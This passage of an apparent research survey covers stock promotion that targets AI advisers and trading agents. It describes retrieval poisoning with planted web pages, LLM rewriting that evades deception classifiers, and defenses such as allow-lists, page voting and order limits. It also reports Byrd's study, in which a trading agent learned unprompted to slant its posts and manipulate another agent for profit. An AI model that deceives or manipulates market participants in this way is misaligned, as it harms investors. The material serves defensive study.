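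Synchronized agents could also make it harder for the promoter to sell at a high price. Each time Wang and Saxena's agent decided to trade, it set a stop-loss, a price at which it would automatically sell to limit losses. If many agents bought at about the same time and set similar limits, the promoter's first sales could trigger all of theirs. The price would then collapse while the promoter still had most of the shares left to sell. Human investors, who often hesitate to sell at a loss, might give the promoter more time.

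Real agents will differ more than this example assumes, because their owners choose different stocks, risk settings and news sources, and some owners approve every order themselves. Nobody has published data on how similarly customers' agents trade, so it is unclear whether 1,000 of them would behave more like one large investor or 1,000 separate ones.

### An agent that learned to slant its posts

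An AI trading agent could also become the promoter, even if nobody tells it to manipulate anything. Byrd (2025) tested this in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, using a simulated market that replayed real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one exchange-traded fund over five days.

One agent learned by trial and error to increase the value of its portfolio. About every 30 seconds, it chose how many shares to buy or sell and picked a number between −1 and 1. A small language model turned that number into a social media post, ranging from extremely negative to extremely positive. The agent had no information about what the number did. About once a minute, a second agent read a sample of posts, judged whether they were mostly positive or negative, and bought or sold accordingly.

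Byrd first ran both agents in the same market without letting the first one post. When it could post, its average daily profit rose 50%, from about $533 to $803, and it did better in seven of the nine securities. The agent that read the posts lost 14% more on average. Byrd concludes that the first agent had learned to influence the second one's trades for its own benefit.

The 14% amounts to little money, because the second agent's average loss grew only from about $17 to $20 a day. The first agent gained about $270 a day, so nearly all of that money must have come from its trades with the replayed historical orders. Real traders could have reacted by changing their prices or stopping trading, but the replayed orders could not.

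Some of the 50% gain could be chance, because there were only five days of data and the first agent's daily profit had a standard deviation of between $1,300 and $2,700 for most of the securities. Byrd also measured the gain on the same stretch of trading the agent had practiced on. Without posting, the agent's average profit fell from more than $500 on that stretch to about $20 in a later part of the same day, and the posts' effect might shrink just as much.

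The experiment is better evidence that manipulation can emerge without instructions than of how profitable it would be. The second agent was also an easy target, since it trusted the mood of whatever posts it saw and never learned from its losses. Byrd suggests replacing it with an agent that can learn when to ignore the feed. If most traders learned when to ignore the feed, the first agent would have less reason to keep slanting its posts.

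## Detecting a campaign in the text and in the trades

A campaign to promote a stock can leave signs in the wording of its articles, in the sources AI advisers retrieve and the answers they give, and in the trading accounts of the people who profit. The trading accounts matter most to a prosecutor because the wording cannot show who profited.

### Deceptive style in articles written by people

Kogan and colleagues tested whether wording alone could expose the paid articles on Seeking Alpha. They used a program that counts words in more than 80 categories and gives each text an authenticity score from 0 to 100. The exact formula is secret, but research on lying suggests what goes into it. Truthful people tend to say "I" and "me" more often than liars, write longer sentences, give more detail about time and place, and use fewer words like "could", which hint at an event without asserting it.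 The paid articles scored 19 on average, while unpaid articles by the same authors scored 33.

The researchers turned each score into a probability with Bayes' rule:

P(fake | score) = P(score | fake) × P(fake) ÷ P(score)

An article counted as fake if its probability of being fake was above 20% and as genuine if that probability was below 1%. Articles in between stayed unclassified.

| Program's verdict | Paid articles | Unpaid articles |
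|---|---|---|
| Fake | 17 | 1 |
| Genuine | 17 | 148 |
| Unclassified | 137 | 185 |

When the program labeled an article fake, it was right 17 times out of 18. But it caught only 10% of the paid articles and left 64% of all articles unclassified.

The program would also raise more false alarms in ordinary use, where fakes are rarer than in this test, in which a third of the articles were paid. It flagged 2.8% of articles in the wider collection from Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool. The researchers estimated that the flagged articles had a 45% chance of being fake on average, so more than half were probably genuine. Investors could not have used the method when the paid articles came out, because the researchers calibrated it on fakes that were exposed only later.

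*Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction*, by Clarke and colleagues, reports that machine learning could identify fake articles from their language, although commenters could not and Seeking Alpha's editors did little better. According to Advisor Perspectives, the editors scored articles on how convincing, actionable and well presented they were. A skilled promoter's article would score well on all three.

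A program trained to detect fake articles could also score well just by recognizing articles about small healthcare companies. The online appendix to *Fake News, Investor Attention, and Market Reaction* shows that 72% of the 322 fake articles in the full collection concerned healthcare companies, compared with 18% of the 14,196 legitimate ones. The companies in the fake articles were also far smaller. A fairer test would use the 248 fake articles that the researchers matched with legitimate ones about similar companies.

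An article's subject matter is another clue. CU Boulder's *The rising threat of fake news in financial markets* reports that 57% of fake articles discussed accounting, compared with 88% of genuine ones. But Liu and Moss, whose study produced the 57% figure, counted an article as fake if Kogan and colleagues' method flagged it, and dropped articles it left unclassified. The articles counted as fake are therefore ones that sound deceptive, and some of them may be honest.

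Even if the percentages held for proven fakes, they would make a weak test. If 3% of articles were fake, an article with no accounting in it would have only a 10% chance of being fake. A fake can also contain a lot of accounting. One of the paid articles about Galena discussed management's forecast of a 10% to 15% market share, called it conservative, and suggested that the share could reach 30%.

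### When a language model does the writing

Most of these clues are stylistic, and a language model can change the style of a text without changing its claims. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, tested this on true and invented personal stories. Their classifier was right 78% of the time before anyone tried to fool it. They then chose stories that it had classified correctly and confidently, and asked people and a language model to rewrite them to change the classification.

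The classifier caught 9% of the deceptive statements after the language model rewrote them, compared with 47% after people did. The model succeeded in making only 4% of true statements look deceptive, apparently because it made the same generic, honest-sounding changes to everything. If so, routine AI editing might make a stock promotion look more honest even if nobody intended that.

The attackers had an advantage in this test because they saw the classifier's verdict after each attempt and could try up to ten times. After the model's rewriting, the classifier still scored a randomly chosen true statement as more truthful than a randomly chosen lie 77% of the time, so a stricter cutoff might catch some of the lies it missed.

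Asking a language model to judge the article has similar problems. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested how well three small, older models classified general news articles as real or fake. When fake articles were written in the style of respected newspapers and real ones in the style of tabloids, the models' accuracy fell to between 56% and 69% of its original level, but their confidence stayed the same.

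That drop probably overstates the benefit to a promoter. Nearly all of it came from rewriting articles in a sensational or emotional tone, while neutral rewriting had little effect. A promoter has no reason to sensationalize other people's honest news. The researchers also did not report errors on real and fake articles separately, so we can't tell how many disguised fakes went undetected.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes research in which fake news that imitated reputable outlets cut earlier detectors' F1 scores by up to 38%. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged items that are fake, with recall, the share of fakes that the detector flags. The same paper cites evidence that detectors flag AI-written fakes more readily than human-written ones but also misclassify real news paraphrased by AI. Such detectors are partly recognizing AI writing, which honest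 companies also use.

AI-written text may also carry traces of the model that produced it. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) describes a method that asks a model to reconstruct an article as fake news and measures the probability the model assigns to the original words. Those probabilities tend to be higher for AI-written fakes than for real news. According to the paper, the difference shrinks when fakes imitate authentic news, so the method concentrates on the most revealing fragments. It also relies on the model that wrote the article having been told to write fake news. A promoter who supplied a false fact and asked for an ordinary article might leave a fainter trace.

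The most relevant tests use financial news. In *All That Glisters Is Not Gold*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired 1,826 paragraphs with versions in which GPT-4.1 had changed a number, reversed the outlook, exaggerated the tone or altered the explanation for an event. They showed 14 models one paragraph at a time and asked whether it was true. Guessing would have been right about half the time, and the best model was right 53.6% of the time, or 56.7% after seeing some examples. When the models saw both versions and had to identify the kind of change, their accuracy was 85% to 97%.

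Hoang and Nguyen (2026), in *Fact4ac at the Financial Misinformation Detection Challenge Task*, seem to contradict this. They trained models on the same kind of data and reached 95% to 96% accuracy without showing the models the original. But one of their examples suggests that the models relied on something other than lie detection. Hilton's shares were up 11.2% since its last earnings report in the true headline and 0.6% in the false one, and nothing in the wording shows which number is right.

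Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, reached 96%. The remaining misses were concentrated in stories the model had not seen in either version during training. The models may therefore have recognized familiar stories or learned patterns in GPT-4.1's edits. A promoter's invented contract would be a new story, so the 96% is a poor guide to how often such a detector would catch it.

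### Filtering what an adviser retrieves

An AI adviser could screen each passage before its model uses it. Zhang and colleagues tested three cheap ways of doing this, based on how predictable a text is to a language model. The best known is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word)

Predictable text has low perplexity. Some older attacks used garbled strings of words, which are easy to filter out because their perplexity is high. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets of user-generated content containing planted text with 300 clean snippets of the same length.

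The three methods scored between 0.615 and 0.675 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen planted snippet as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The methods reached even these scores only by treating fluent text as suspicious. The planted snippets read more smoothly than ordinary forum posts, so a conventional filter, which removes less fluent text, would have removed real users' comments and kept the promotion.

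Asking a language model to inspect each passage takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking only user-generated content would increase their three systems' model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase them by 33% to 61%. They did not measure how many planted passages these checks would catch. In Zhang and Stadie's experiment, such checks caught almost all the fakes but also flagged nearly half of the genuine articles.

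Wang and Saxena explain why better software may not solve this problem. Suppose two reports each say that police arrested a chief executive last night, but at different companies. Both name a source and sound urgent, but only one arrest happened. A filter that uses only the text cannot tell them apart, so blocking more reports like the false one will also block more like the true one. A filter that could check a court record or another news service would not have this limitation.

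The argument applies to well-made reports of recent events. A text filter can still catch clumsy spam, copied articles or self-contradictory claims.

### Why most alarms would be false

Imagine that an adviser's searches return 10,000 passages about small companies in a day, of which 1%, or 100, are planted. A filter catches 90% of the planted passages and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It flags 90 planted passages and 495 genuine ones, so only 15% of its alarms are right. The general formula is:

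share of alarms that are right = r × p ÷ (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Here p is the share of passages that are planted, r is the share of planted passages the filter catches, and f is the share of genuine passages it wrongly flags.

| Planted share | Caught | Genuine wrongly flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 1% | 98% | 46% | 2% |

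The last row uses the rates from Zhang and Stadie's experiment, and the other inputs are invented. Cutting false alarms helps far more here than catching the last few planted passages, and a filter that stops every attack by blocking most of the news is useless. For this reason, Wang and Saxena want researchers to compare defenses at the same false-alarm rate on realistic news.

### Auditing the answers

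Zhang and colleagues also tried to detect manipulation in the finished reports. They compared each report that named an invented product with a report on the same question from a run without planted text. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, these pairs averaged 0.86 to 0.89. Clean reports on different questions within a topic averaged only 0.72 to 0.80. The planted text changed only a sentence or two, so a detector that flagged unusual reports would have missed the manipulated ones.

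Repeated clean answers to the same question would have been a better baseline, but an investor would still have no clean copy of the report to compare with the one on the screen.

An auditor could ask AI advisers the same questions every day and record which stocks the answers name and which pages they cite. If a tiny company suddenly appeared in many answers, and the citations led to a few new pages, somebody could check those pages against the company's filings. News of a real contract would produce the same pattern, so the audit would only supply leads. It would also preserve answers that otherwise leave no public record.

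The number of questions depends on how often the stock appears. If it is in a share m of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a promoted stock at least once, an auditor must ask the same question 29 times if the stock appears in 10% of answers and 299 times if it appears in 1%. A broad question can reveal any promoted stock, but an auditor who asks about companies by name must check each one separately. Asking about 5,000 small companies 30 times each would take 150,000 answers per round. The auditor may also get different answers than an investor would, because some assistants use saved facts about the user.

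Parts of such an audit already exist. Euronext advises listed companies to check what chatbots say about them every quarter, researchers at Spain's securities regulator have tested AI stock recommendations, and Podqi has audited chatbots for fake shops. It is unclear whether anyone continuously audits answers about small stocks. AI companies are best placed to do it because they could count how often their own systems name each stock, without having to ask extra questions.

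### What unusual trading can reveal

Exchanges and regulators can look for manipulation without seeing the promotion. Their software compares a stock's price and volume with its own history and looks for jumps that no company news explains. Investigators then ask brokers to identify the customers who bought before the jump and those who sold during it. Accounts that seem unrelated may share an address, a device or a source of money, or repeatedly trade within seconds of each other.

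The jump in Biozone's volume after its paid article would stand out in any such comparison, but buying prompted only by AI answers might not. If the $250,000 of buying in the earlier example were spread over three months, it would come to about $4,000 a day, less than 1% of the stock's normal trading.

A campaign slow enough to escape trading surveillance would usually fail to raise the price, so most of the campaigns that surveillance misses would be unsuccessful. The exception is a campaign by a large shareholder who only needs buyers for their shares. That shareholder could profit without causing a jump in the trading data that would prompt an investigation.

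Detection is much more advanced for crypto pumps, where researchers can read the organizers' messages. In *PumpSense*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) manually reviewed 283,017 messages from 39 Telegram groups and found 2,246 announcements that started a pump. They trained detectors on older messages and tested them on the newest. The detectors processed 11 messages at a time.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Time per group of messages |
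|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM, a fast decision-tree program | 71% | 88% | 9.4 microseconds |
| BGE-M3, a language model trained for the task | 89% | 78% | 50 milliseconds |
| A general GPT model | 68% | 62% | 0.6 seconds |

Most earlier methods track prices and volumes, and Mahrous and Di Pietro report that these methods detect abnormal trading tens of seconds to minutes after it starts. A pump like ChatCoin's may already have peaked by then, so an alarm based on market data would often come too late to protect buyers, though it could still help an investigator.

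All 39 groups were known to organize pumps, which makes detection easier. If about 1% of the message groups contained an announcement, BGE-M3's results imply roughly one false alarm per 1,000 message groups without one. If the same detector scanned all kinds of chats, and only one message group in 10,000 announced a pump, about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

*Real-Time Machine Learning Detection of Telegram-Based Pump-and-Dump Schemes* (Bolz, Patsias and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for predicting which coin a pump will target. The system ranked the real target among its top five out of 50 coins in 24 of 43 pumps (56%), compared with the 10% expected from random guessing. That is a useful warning for an exchange, but the system left the target out of its top five in the other 19 pumps.

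Little of this applies directly to planted web pages, because a pump group has to name its target so that members can buy together, while a promoter who writes for AI advisers does not have to announce anything. These detectors would help mainly if the promoter also used a group chat, as the most effective campaigns probably would.

### Connecting the text to the person who profits

Investigators need separate evidence to show who wrote an article and who made money from the trading around it. In the Galena case, they had both. Contracts and emails connected the company to the writers, and trading records showed Lidingo selling its shares. Mitts had only public market data and could not prove who had bought the put options, but a regulator with access to brokerage accounts could check.

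Websites can also help identify the author. Kogan and colleagues note that Seeking Alpha and Motley Fool claim to know the real identities behind pseudonyms, and that the SEC subpoenaed this information in the cases the researchers studied. A promoter's own site has no outside publisher to subpoena, so investigators would have to rely on payments for the domain or hosting. If the promoter hired a GEO company, its invoices and instructions could serve as evidence, as Ahn's emails did in the Galena case.

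### Laws against hidden payments and false claims

In the United States, Section 17(b) of the Securities Act of 1933 requires anyone who publicizes a security in return for payment from the company, an underwriter or a dealer to disclose the payment and its amount. The SEC does not have to prove that the article was false or that anyone bought the stock. Advisor Perspectives reports that settlements in the 2017 crackdown ranged from $2,200 to $4.8 million, and that the SEC charged writers, promotion firms and some of the companies but none of the websites.

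Section 17(b) doesn't apply to shareholders who write their own promotional pages, because they receive no payment from the company. A paid writer who properly discloses the payment on the page has complied with the section, even if an AI adviser repeats the praise and leaves out the disclosure.

Shareholders who lie about a stock can still break the general antifraud rules, chiefly Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and the SEC's Rule 10b-5. The SEC must show a false or misleading statement, or another deceptive scheme, in connection with buying or selling a security. It must also show that the matter was important enough to affect a reasonable investor's decision, and that the person intended to deceive or, in most courts, was extremely reckless. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a person who knowingly spreads someone else's false statements can be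 liable for taking part in a fraudulent scheme. A GEO company that knowingly placed a client's lies could therefore be liable.

The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation, which has a UK version, focuses on market effects. It prohibits spreading information, including online, that is likely to give false or misleading signals about a security's supply, demand or price, if the person knew or should have known it was false or misleading. It also prohibits taking a position in a security, publishing an opinion about it and profiting from the effect without properly disclosing the conflict of interest, which could apply even if the opinion were sincere.

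China has no law specific to GEO. GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China* says that most authorities and commentators think existing laws on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights cover abusive practices. After the March 2026 broadcast about the invented wristband, GALA expected closer scrutiny and possibly new rules. Proposals that year included introducing credibility ratings for GEO services and adding a clause on AI data poisoning to the unfair competition law. China's Securities Law also prohibits fabricating or spreading false information that disrupts the market, so a false claim about a stock could be illegal even if the GEO proposals are not adopted.

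### When a machine read the lie

If an investor buys a stock because a chat assistant repeated a false claim from a web page, a person has still been misled. Under the UK's Financial Services Act 2012, it can be a crime to make a knowingly false statement to induce someone to invest, even if someone else received the statement. This appears to cover a false page that reaches an investor through an AI answer.

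A trading agent raises a harder question because its owner may never see the claim. The Market Abuse Regulation largely avoids this problem, since giving false signals to the market is enough for a breach. Under the UK's Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation by submitting it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". A court would still have to decide whether publishing a web page for an agent to find counts as submitting it to that agent.

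US law is less explicit. Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud "upon any person", and a prosecutor would probably argue that the victim was the agent's owner, whose money bought the shares. Materiality depends on what a reasonable investor would consider important, so the prosecutor would not have to explain how the model weighed the claim. A defendant could reply that no person believed the claim, and it is unclear how a court would rule.

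Intent may be easier to prove when a page hides text from human readers but leaves it for software to read, because that is hard to explain innocently. Ordinary GEO is much weaker evidence, because honest companies also want AI systems to find their pages. A prosecutor would still need to show that the promoter knew the claim was false, or hid a payment that the law required them to disclose.

Investors who sue for their losses under Rule 10b-5 also generally have to show that they relied on the false statement. Courts can presume reliance when a stock trades in an efficient market, where prices quickly reflect public information, but many tiny stocks would not qualify. An investor might then need the answer they received and a record of the web pages it drew on, and the AI company may be the only one with that record.

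## Defenses in the assistant and at the broker

Prosecutions often come years after investors have lost their money. AI companies can act sooner, when an adviser selects sources, combines them and writes an answer, and brokers can act when someone places an order.

### Choosing which pages to read

The simplest defense is to ignore pages that anyone can add to. Zhang and colleagues reran their 176 questions in Co-STORM with eight large platforms blocked, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Blocking these platforms stops their attack because the planted text was on such pages.

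Zhang and colleagues conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, though it is hard to tell by how much. Co-STORM did not look for pages to replace the blocked ones, so it read an average of 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. When a language model graded the reports, the average score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. But they warn that these scores mostly reflect how well the system writes. The scores might not fall when blocking removes a forum post in which a customer explains that a battery maker's product keeps failing.

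A promoter could respond by publishing on sites the blocklist did not cover, such as small forums and Seeking Alpha, which carried the paid articles about Galena.

An allow-list is stricter, because the adviser reads only approved publishers. Lu and Zhang limited one of their forecasters to the 2,000 publishers that appeared most often in their news archive. Five fake articles from obscure sites then moved 14% of forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 74% without the allow-list. About as many forecasts change when the forecaster runs again as changed under the allow-list. The restriction did not reduce accuracy on ordinary news. But when the researchers put approved publishers' names on the same fake articles, 77% of forecasts changed, because the forecaster could not verify the names.

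An adviser that browses the live web can check the address a page came from, which is harder to fake than a name. It has to check the exact address, because the 2015 Twitter takeover hoax used a site that imitated Bloomberg's. Even a genuine, approved site may carry paid articles. Limiting the adviser to a list of approved sites also disadvantages small companies the most, because large publishers rarely write about them.

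Selecting pages more strictly by relevance can increase the share of fake ones. Lu and Zhang's more skeptical forecaster kept no more than five articles, while the plainer one kept up to ten. Fake articles scored an average of 5.8 out of 6 for relevance to the questions, compared with 3.4 for real ones. They filled 3.7 of the skeptical forecaster's five places and 4.1 of the plainer one's ten, so the stricter selection mostly removed genuine news.

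### Filings and signatures

Another option, suggested by Wang and Saxena, is for trading agents to act only on claims that a company has published through a verifiable channel, such as a filing in EDGAR, the SEC's public database. If an agent read that a battery maker had won a $40 million contract, it would look for the company's own announcement and treat the report as unconfirmed until it found one. Wang and Saxena did not test this, and they say the infrastructure it needs does not exist yet.

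The rule would also block a lot of true news. Journalists often report an event before the company does, and a company has no reason to confirm an article that exposes its own fraud. The rule would have blocked the article that revealed Galena's payments to promoters when it came out.

A genuine signature proves who published a claim, but not that the claim is true. If Touchstone's board had believed the forged takeover bid and announced it, an authentic announcement would have reported a fake bid. Hackers can also take over a real account, as they did at the Associated Press. And a company can lie about itself, so a promoter who works with its managers might get a false claim into an official press release.

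Requiring provenance still helps, because it forces a promoter to deceive a company, break into its systems or recruit someone inside it. Unlike an anonymous page, a false filing also gives investigators a company and usually a named officer to question.

### Letting each page vote

An adviser normally gives the model all the retrieved pages at once, so one planted page can influence the whole answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense called RobustRAG, which uses an approach known as isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question separately from each page, or from small groups of pages, and the system then combines the answers.

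Suppose an adviser retrieves seven pages about small battery makers, one of them planted. Reading each page alone, the model picks company A from four pages, company B from two and the promoted company from the planted one, so company A wins the vote. The planted page gets only one vote, however persuasive it is, so the promoter would need at least five planted pages to beat company A.

Real answers rarely match word for word, so one version of RobustRAG counts keywords. Each separate answer can add a keyword to the count only once. The model then writes the final answer from the most common keywords, without seeing the pages again.

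In tests with older models, RobustRAG cut the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. For some questions, Xiang and colleagues could also prove that the answer would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote, as long as the number of malicious passages was within a limit. On one set of questions, the system answered 71% correctly without an attack, and they could prove this protection for 38% of the questions. Most of their tests assumed one malicious passage among about ten.

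The guarantee holds only if useful genuine passages outnumber malicious ones. A page that does not address the question is not useful, which is a serious problem for claims about small companies. Suppose an investor asks whether a tiny battery maker has won a large contract, when it has not. Six genuine pages describe the company without mentioning a contract, because people seldom report that a company has not won one. One planted page says that it has. If the system ignores the six genuine pages, it will accept the false claim. If it instead counts them as evidence against the contract, it will also reject a real contract on the day the first newspaper reports it.

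Broad questions have a different weakness. If six genuine pages each recommend a different company, two planted pages that both recommend the same company can win a simple vote.

Lu and Zhang tested a version of this defense in which the forecaster made one forecast per article, plus one without any article, and used the median. With one planted article, 18% of forecasts changed sides, which is close to ordinary variation. With five, 52% did, because there were only about seven forecasts per question, so the planted articles could determine the median. The defense improved the forecaster's Brier score on ordinary news from 0.250 to 0.222, so the main burden it added was the extra computation.

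Reading pages in groups lets the model compare them, but a larger group is more likely to include a planted page. *PRA-RAG* (2026) gives a condition that shows this tradeoff:

C(K − t, n) > ½ × C(K, n)

Here K is the number of retrieved pages, t is the number of planted ones, n is the number in each group, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The condition requires more than half of all possible groups to be free of planted pages. With ten retrieved pages, it gives these limits:

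| Pages in each group | Planted pages it can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 |

Search rankings can help an assistant decide which pages to trust. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has a model answer from each page separately, then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of pages whose answers do not contradict one another. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked pages, because reaching the top of the search results is difficult.

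Their main proof assumes that the attacker controls at most a fifth of the pages and that the contradiction checker rarely makes mistakes. The checker they used was about 91% accurate on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately hard one. A planted report of a new contract might not contradict anything on the older pages, so the system could keep it. When an investor searches for an obscure company by name, the planted page may face so little competition that it ranks first.

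*GuardRAG* (2026) looks for coordination by grouping similar pages and removing suspicious groups. It works less well when the search returns only a few planted pages. It can also remove honest pages that closely agree, which might happen when many news sites carry the same genuine announcement. *ShieldRAG* (2026) looks for fresh evidence by searching again without the pages that produced the first answers, but the new pages can also be planted.

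### Separate analysts or a debate

Trading systems can also use several agents and combine their opinions. Wang and Saxena gave false news to three kinds of agent team and compared them with a single agent. In every design, the agent that made the final decision followed the same trading instructions.

| Design | How it works | Decisions changed by false news |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent reads the news and decides | 75% |
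| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk reviewer, which reports to the trader | 28% |
| Aggregator | Three analysts report separately to an aggregator, which reports to the trader | 9% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views for two rounds, and the trader reads the whole debate | 74% |

With an aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary instead of the original claim. In the debate, the analysts appeared to agree on the false story, and the trader acted on it. The invented event in this test changed 12% of decisions with the aggregator and 100% with the debate.

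Because a team that rarely trades could seem well protected just by doing nothing, Wang and Saxena also compared each team's decisions with the ones it made on the same news without the false item. The aggregator's figure was still about 10%, while the debate's rose to 84%.

The sample was small, with eight stocks and one text for each of five types of false information, so an unusually strong or weak text could have changed the results considerably. The researchers also did not test how the teams react to true breaking news. A team that hedges every surprising report would do well in this experiment, but it might also keep its owner's money in a company whose chief executive really had been arrested.

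Sua and colleagues tried two other ways of combining analysts' reports. In one, a coordinator looked only for reasons to buy, another looked only for reasons to sell, and a third weighed their conclusions. In the other, three coordinators with overlapping tasks reported to a fourth, which was told to give less weight to outliers. When 75% of the social media posts were planted, the first design cut the original team's loss from 4.4 percentage points to 1.3, and the second cut it to 0.8. A repeat with another model gave similar results, but both tests covered one stock for one month.

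### Independent sources

Sua and colleagues poisoned only one analyst's source, while Wang and Saxena's analysts read the same feed from three points of view, so a false story in it could reach them all. Wang and Saxena think that requiring agreement between separate feeds would be a stronger defense, but they did not test it.

Suppose each of three websites has a 10% chance of publishing a certain false report. If they check the facts independently, the chance that all three publish it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If two of them copy the first, the chance is 10%. An adviser that only counts websites would find three sources in both cases.

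An adviser should try to trace each claim to its origin and treat copies as one source. This can fail when a promoter uses several names or pays apparently unrelated writers. It is safer to look for a source that has direct knowledge and that the promoter is unlikely to control. If a battery maker claims to have a contract with a large car company, an announcement from the car company is stronger evidence than ten articles about the battery maker.

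Caixin Global reports that Professor I Lo-fen advises comparing answers from several AI tools. This can catch one model's mistakes, but several tools may have relied on the same planted page.

### Warnings, refusals and visible sources

An adviser could check how heavily a stock trades before recommending it. If trading volume is below a certain level, the adviser could warn the investor that the price is easy to manipulate, or decline to suggest the stock.

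The earlier example used a stock with $500,000 of daily trading, where $250,000 of buying would raise the price by about 4.2%. If advisers refused to recommend stocks with less than $5 million of daily trading, a promoter would need at least $2.5 million of buying for the same rise at the same volatility. If 2% of recipients spent $1,000 each, the adviser would have to make 125,000 recommendations instead of 12,500.

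A promoter could choose a stock just above the limit or trade between accounts to make a stock look more active. A fixed limit would also keep honest small companies out of the answers. When an investor asks about one of these companies by name, refusing to answer may be worse than giving a warning, because the investor might then search the web and find the planted pages anyway.

Visible sources are more useful when the assistant describes them. For example, it could tell the investor that one website reports the contract, that the site does not list its owner, and that the company has filed nothing about the contract. This would help an investor who never opens the link, though a promoter could respond by making the website look more professional. The studies described here did not measure whether such descriptions change what investors buy.

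To protect investors, a warning also has to affect the decision. In the forecasting system based on Bridgewater's design, the supervising model often flagged an event as unconfirmed but rarely changed the forecast. A trading agent could likewise add the word "unconfirmed" to its explanation and still spend all its money on the stock.

### Limits on orders

A broker or an agent's developer can limit how much an agent spends based on an unverified claim. Wang and Saxena propose requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, so that a single unconfirmed report can affect only a small part of a portfolio.

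In the backtest, false good news led an agent with $20,000 of buying power to place about $16,000 of orders. A 5% limit would reduce this to $1,000. To generate $250,000 of buying, a promoter would then need about 2,600 agents watching the stock, up from the earlier estimate of about 163.

The limit has to apply to the total holding, or a promoter could publish a new claim each day and prompt another $1,000 purchase each time. It should also restrict selling less than buying, because an agent that cannot sell after a true report of fraud could lose most of its investment, while missing a good purchase only forgoes a possible gain.

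The drawback of these limits is that the agent also buys less when unconfirmed good news turns out to be true. Wang and Saxena expect developers to adopt them first, because signed news needs new infrastructure, while separate feeds and teams of agents slow each decision. Wang and Saxena have not measured how well the limits work.

Delaying trades would defeat hoaxes that someone quickly corrects, but it would help less against optimistic forecasts. It could hurt the investor if the price jumps while the agent waits and the agent buys at the peak. The agent should therefore check the news and the price again before trading. If agents waited for different lengths of time, their orders would be less likely to arrive together and push up the price.

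Robinhood's built-in agents need human confirmation by default to place an order, but this safeguard is less certain for outside agents. Customers can ask to see an outside agent's order details first. However, Finder, a financial comparison site, reports that Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that some customers did not have them.

Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* describes a tool that simulates an order and returns warnings before the agent places it. When Robinhood wrote that page, outside agents could not sell stocks short, which made them less useful for a short-and-distort scheme. False news could still lead an agent to sell shares its owner already held.

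How well owner approval works depends on the information the owner sees. Showing just the number of shares and the agent's confident summary encourages quick approval. A more useful screen would show that the stock hardly trades, that its price has risen 40% since morning, and that the reason for buying comes from one unconfirmed web page. Someone who approves 20 orders a day may stop reading them, so a broker could reserve the strongest warnings for unusual trades.

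### Comparing defenses fairly

Comparing defenses at the same false-alarm rate, as Wang and Saxena recommend, can change which one looks best. Consider two invented filters:

| Filter | Planted items stopped | Genuine news blocked |
|---|---|---|
| A, strict setting | 90% | 20% |
| A, loose setting | 50% | 2% |
| B | 70% | 2% |

Researchers should publish a filter's results for a range of settings, because the best filter can depend on how much genuine news an owner can tolerate losing. When filters A and B each block 2% of genuine news, B stops more planted items, but A may be the better choice for an owner who can tolerate losing a fifth of the news. If A's developer reports only the strict setting, at which A stops 90% of planted items, readers can't see that B does better at 2%.

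Researchers also need to repeat the comparison after attackers adapt. Lu and Zhang set a filter for unusually predictable text to block 5% of genuine articles, and it removed all the fake ones. When they generated less predictable fake articles, the same filter caught 31%, and the remaining ones still moved 67% of forecasts across the 50% line.

A defense's false-alarm rate also depends on which genuine news the test includes. A defense that never blocks a routine market report might block most true reports of arrests, takeovers and accounting fraud, because they resemble a promoter's most convincing lies. Researchers should also report results for small companies separately. If only 1% of the genuine news in a test concerns small companies, a filter could block all of it and still have a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

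*Socrates-RAG* (2026) recommends measuring a system's reliability together with the share of questions it answers. An adviser that refuses every question about small companies would never repeat a planted claim about them, but it would be useless to anyone researching them.

Many defenses protect only the answers to questions known in advance. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) identifies only two of 56 works on defenses that offer overall protection for unknown future questions or for records that an attacker explores step by step. A developer cannot predict every question investors will ask about a stock, so a defense that works on a fixed test may do worse in use.

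### What AI companies and brokers do now

Some Chinese platforms have announced protections against planted content. According to Caixin Global's AI-generated summary, Tencent's Yuanbao uses several layers of filtering, and Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature. The summary gives no success rates or false-alarm rates for either. It expresses doubt that filtering will be enough, but its evidence is the 250-document result, which concerns training data.

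The summary also reports Anthropic's view that the most durable solution is to train models to judge how trustworthy a source is. That could help an adviser recognize a promotional website, but not verify news from the day before.

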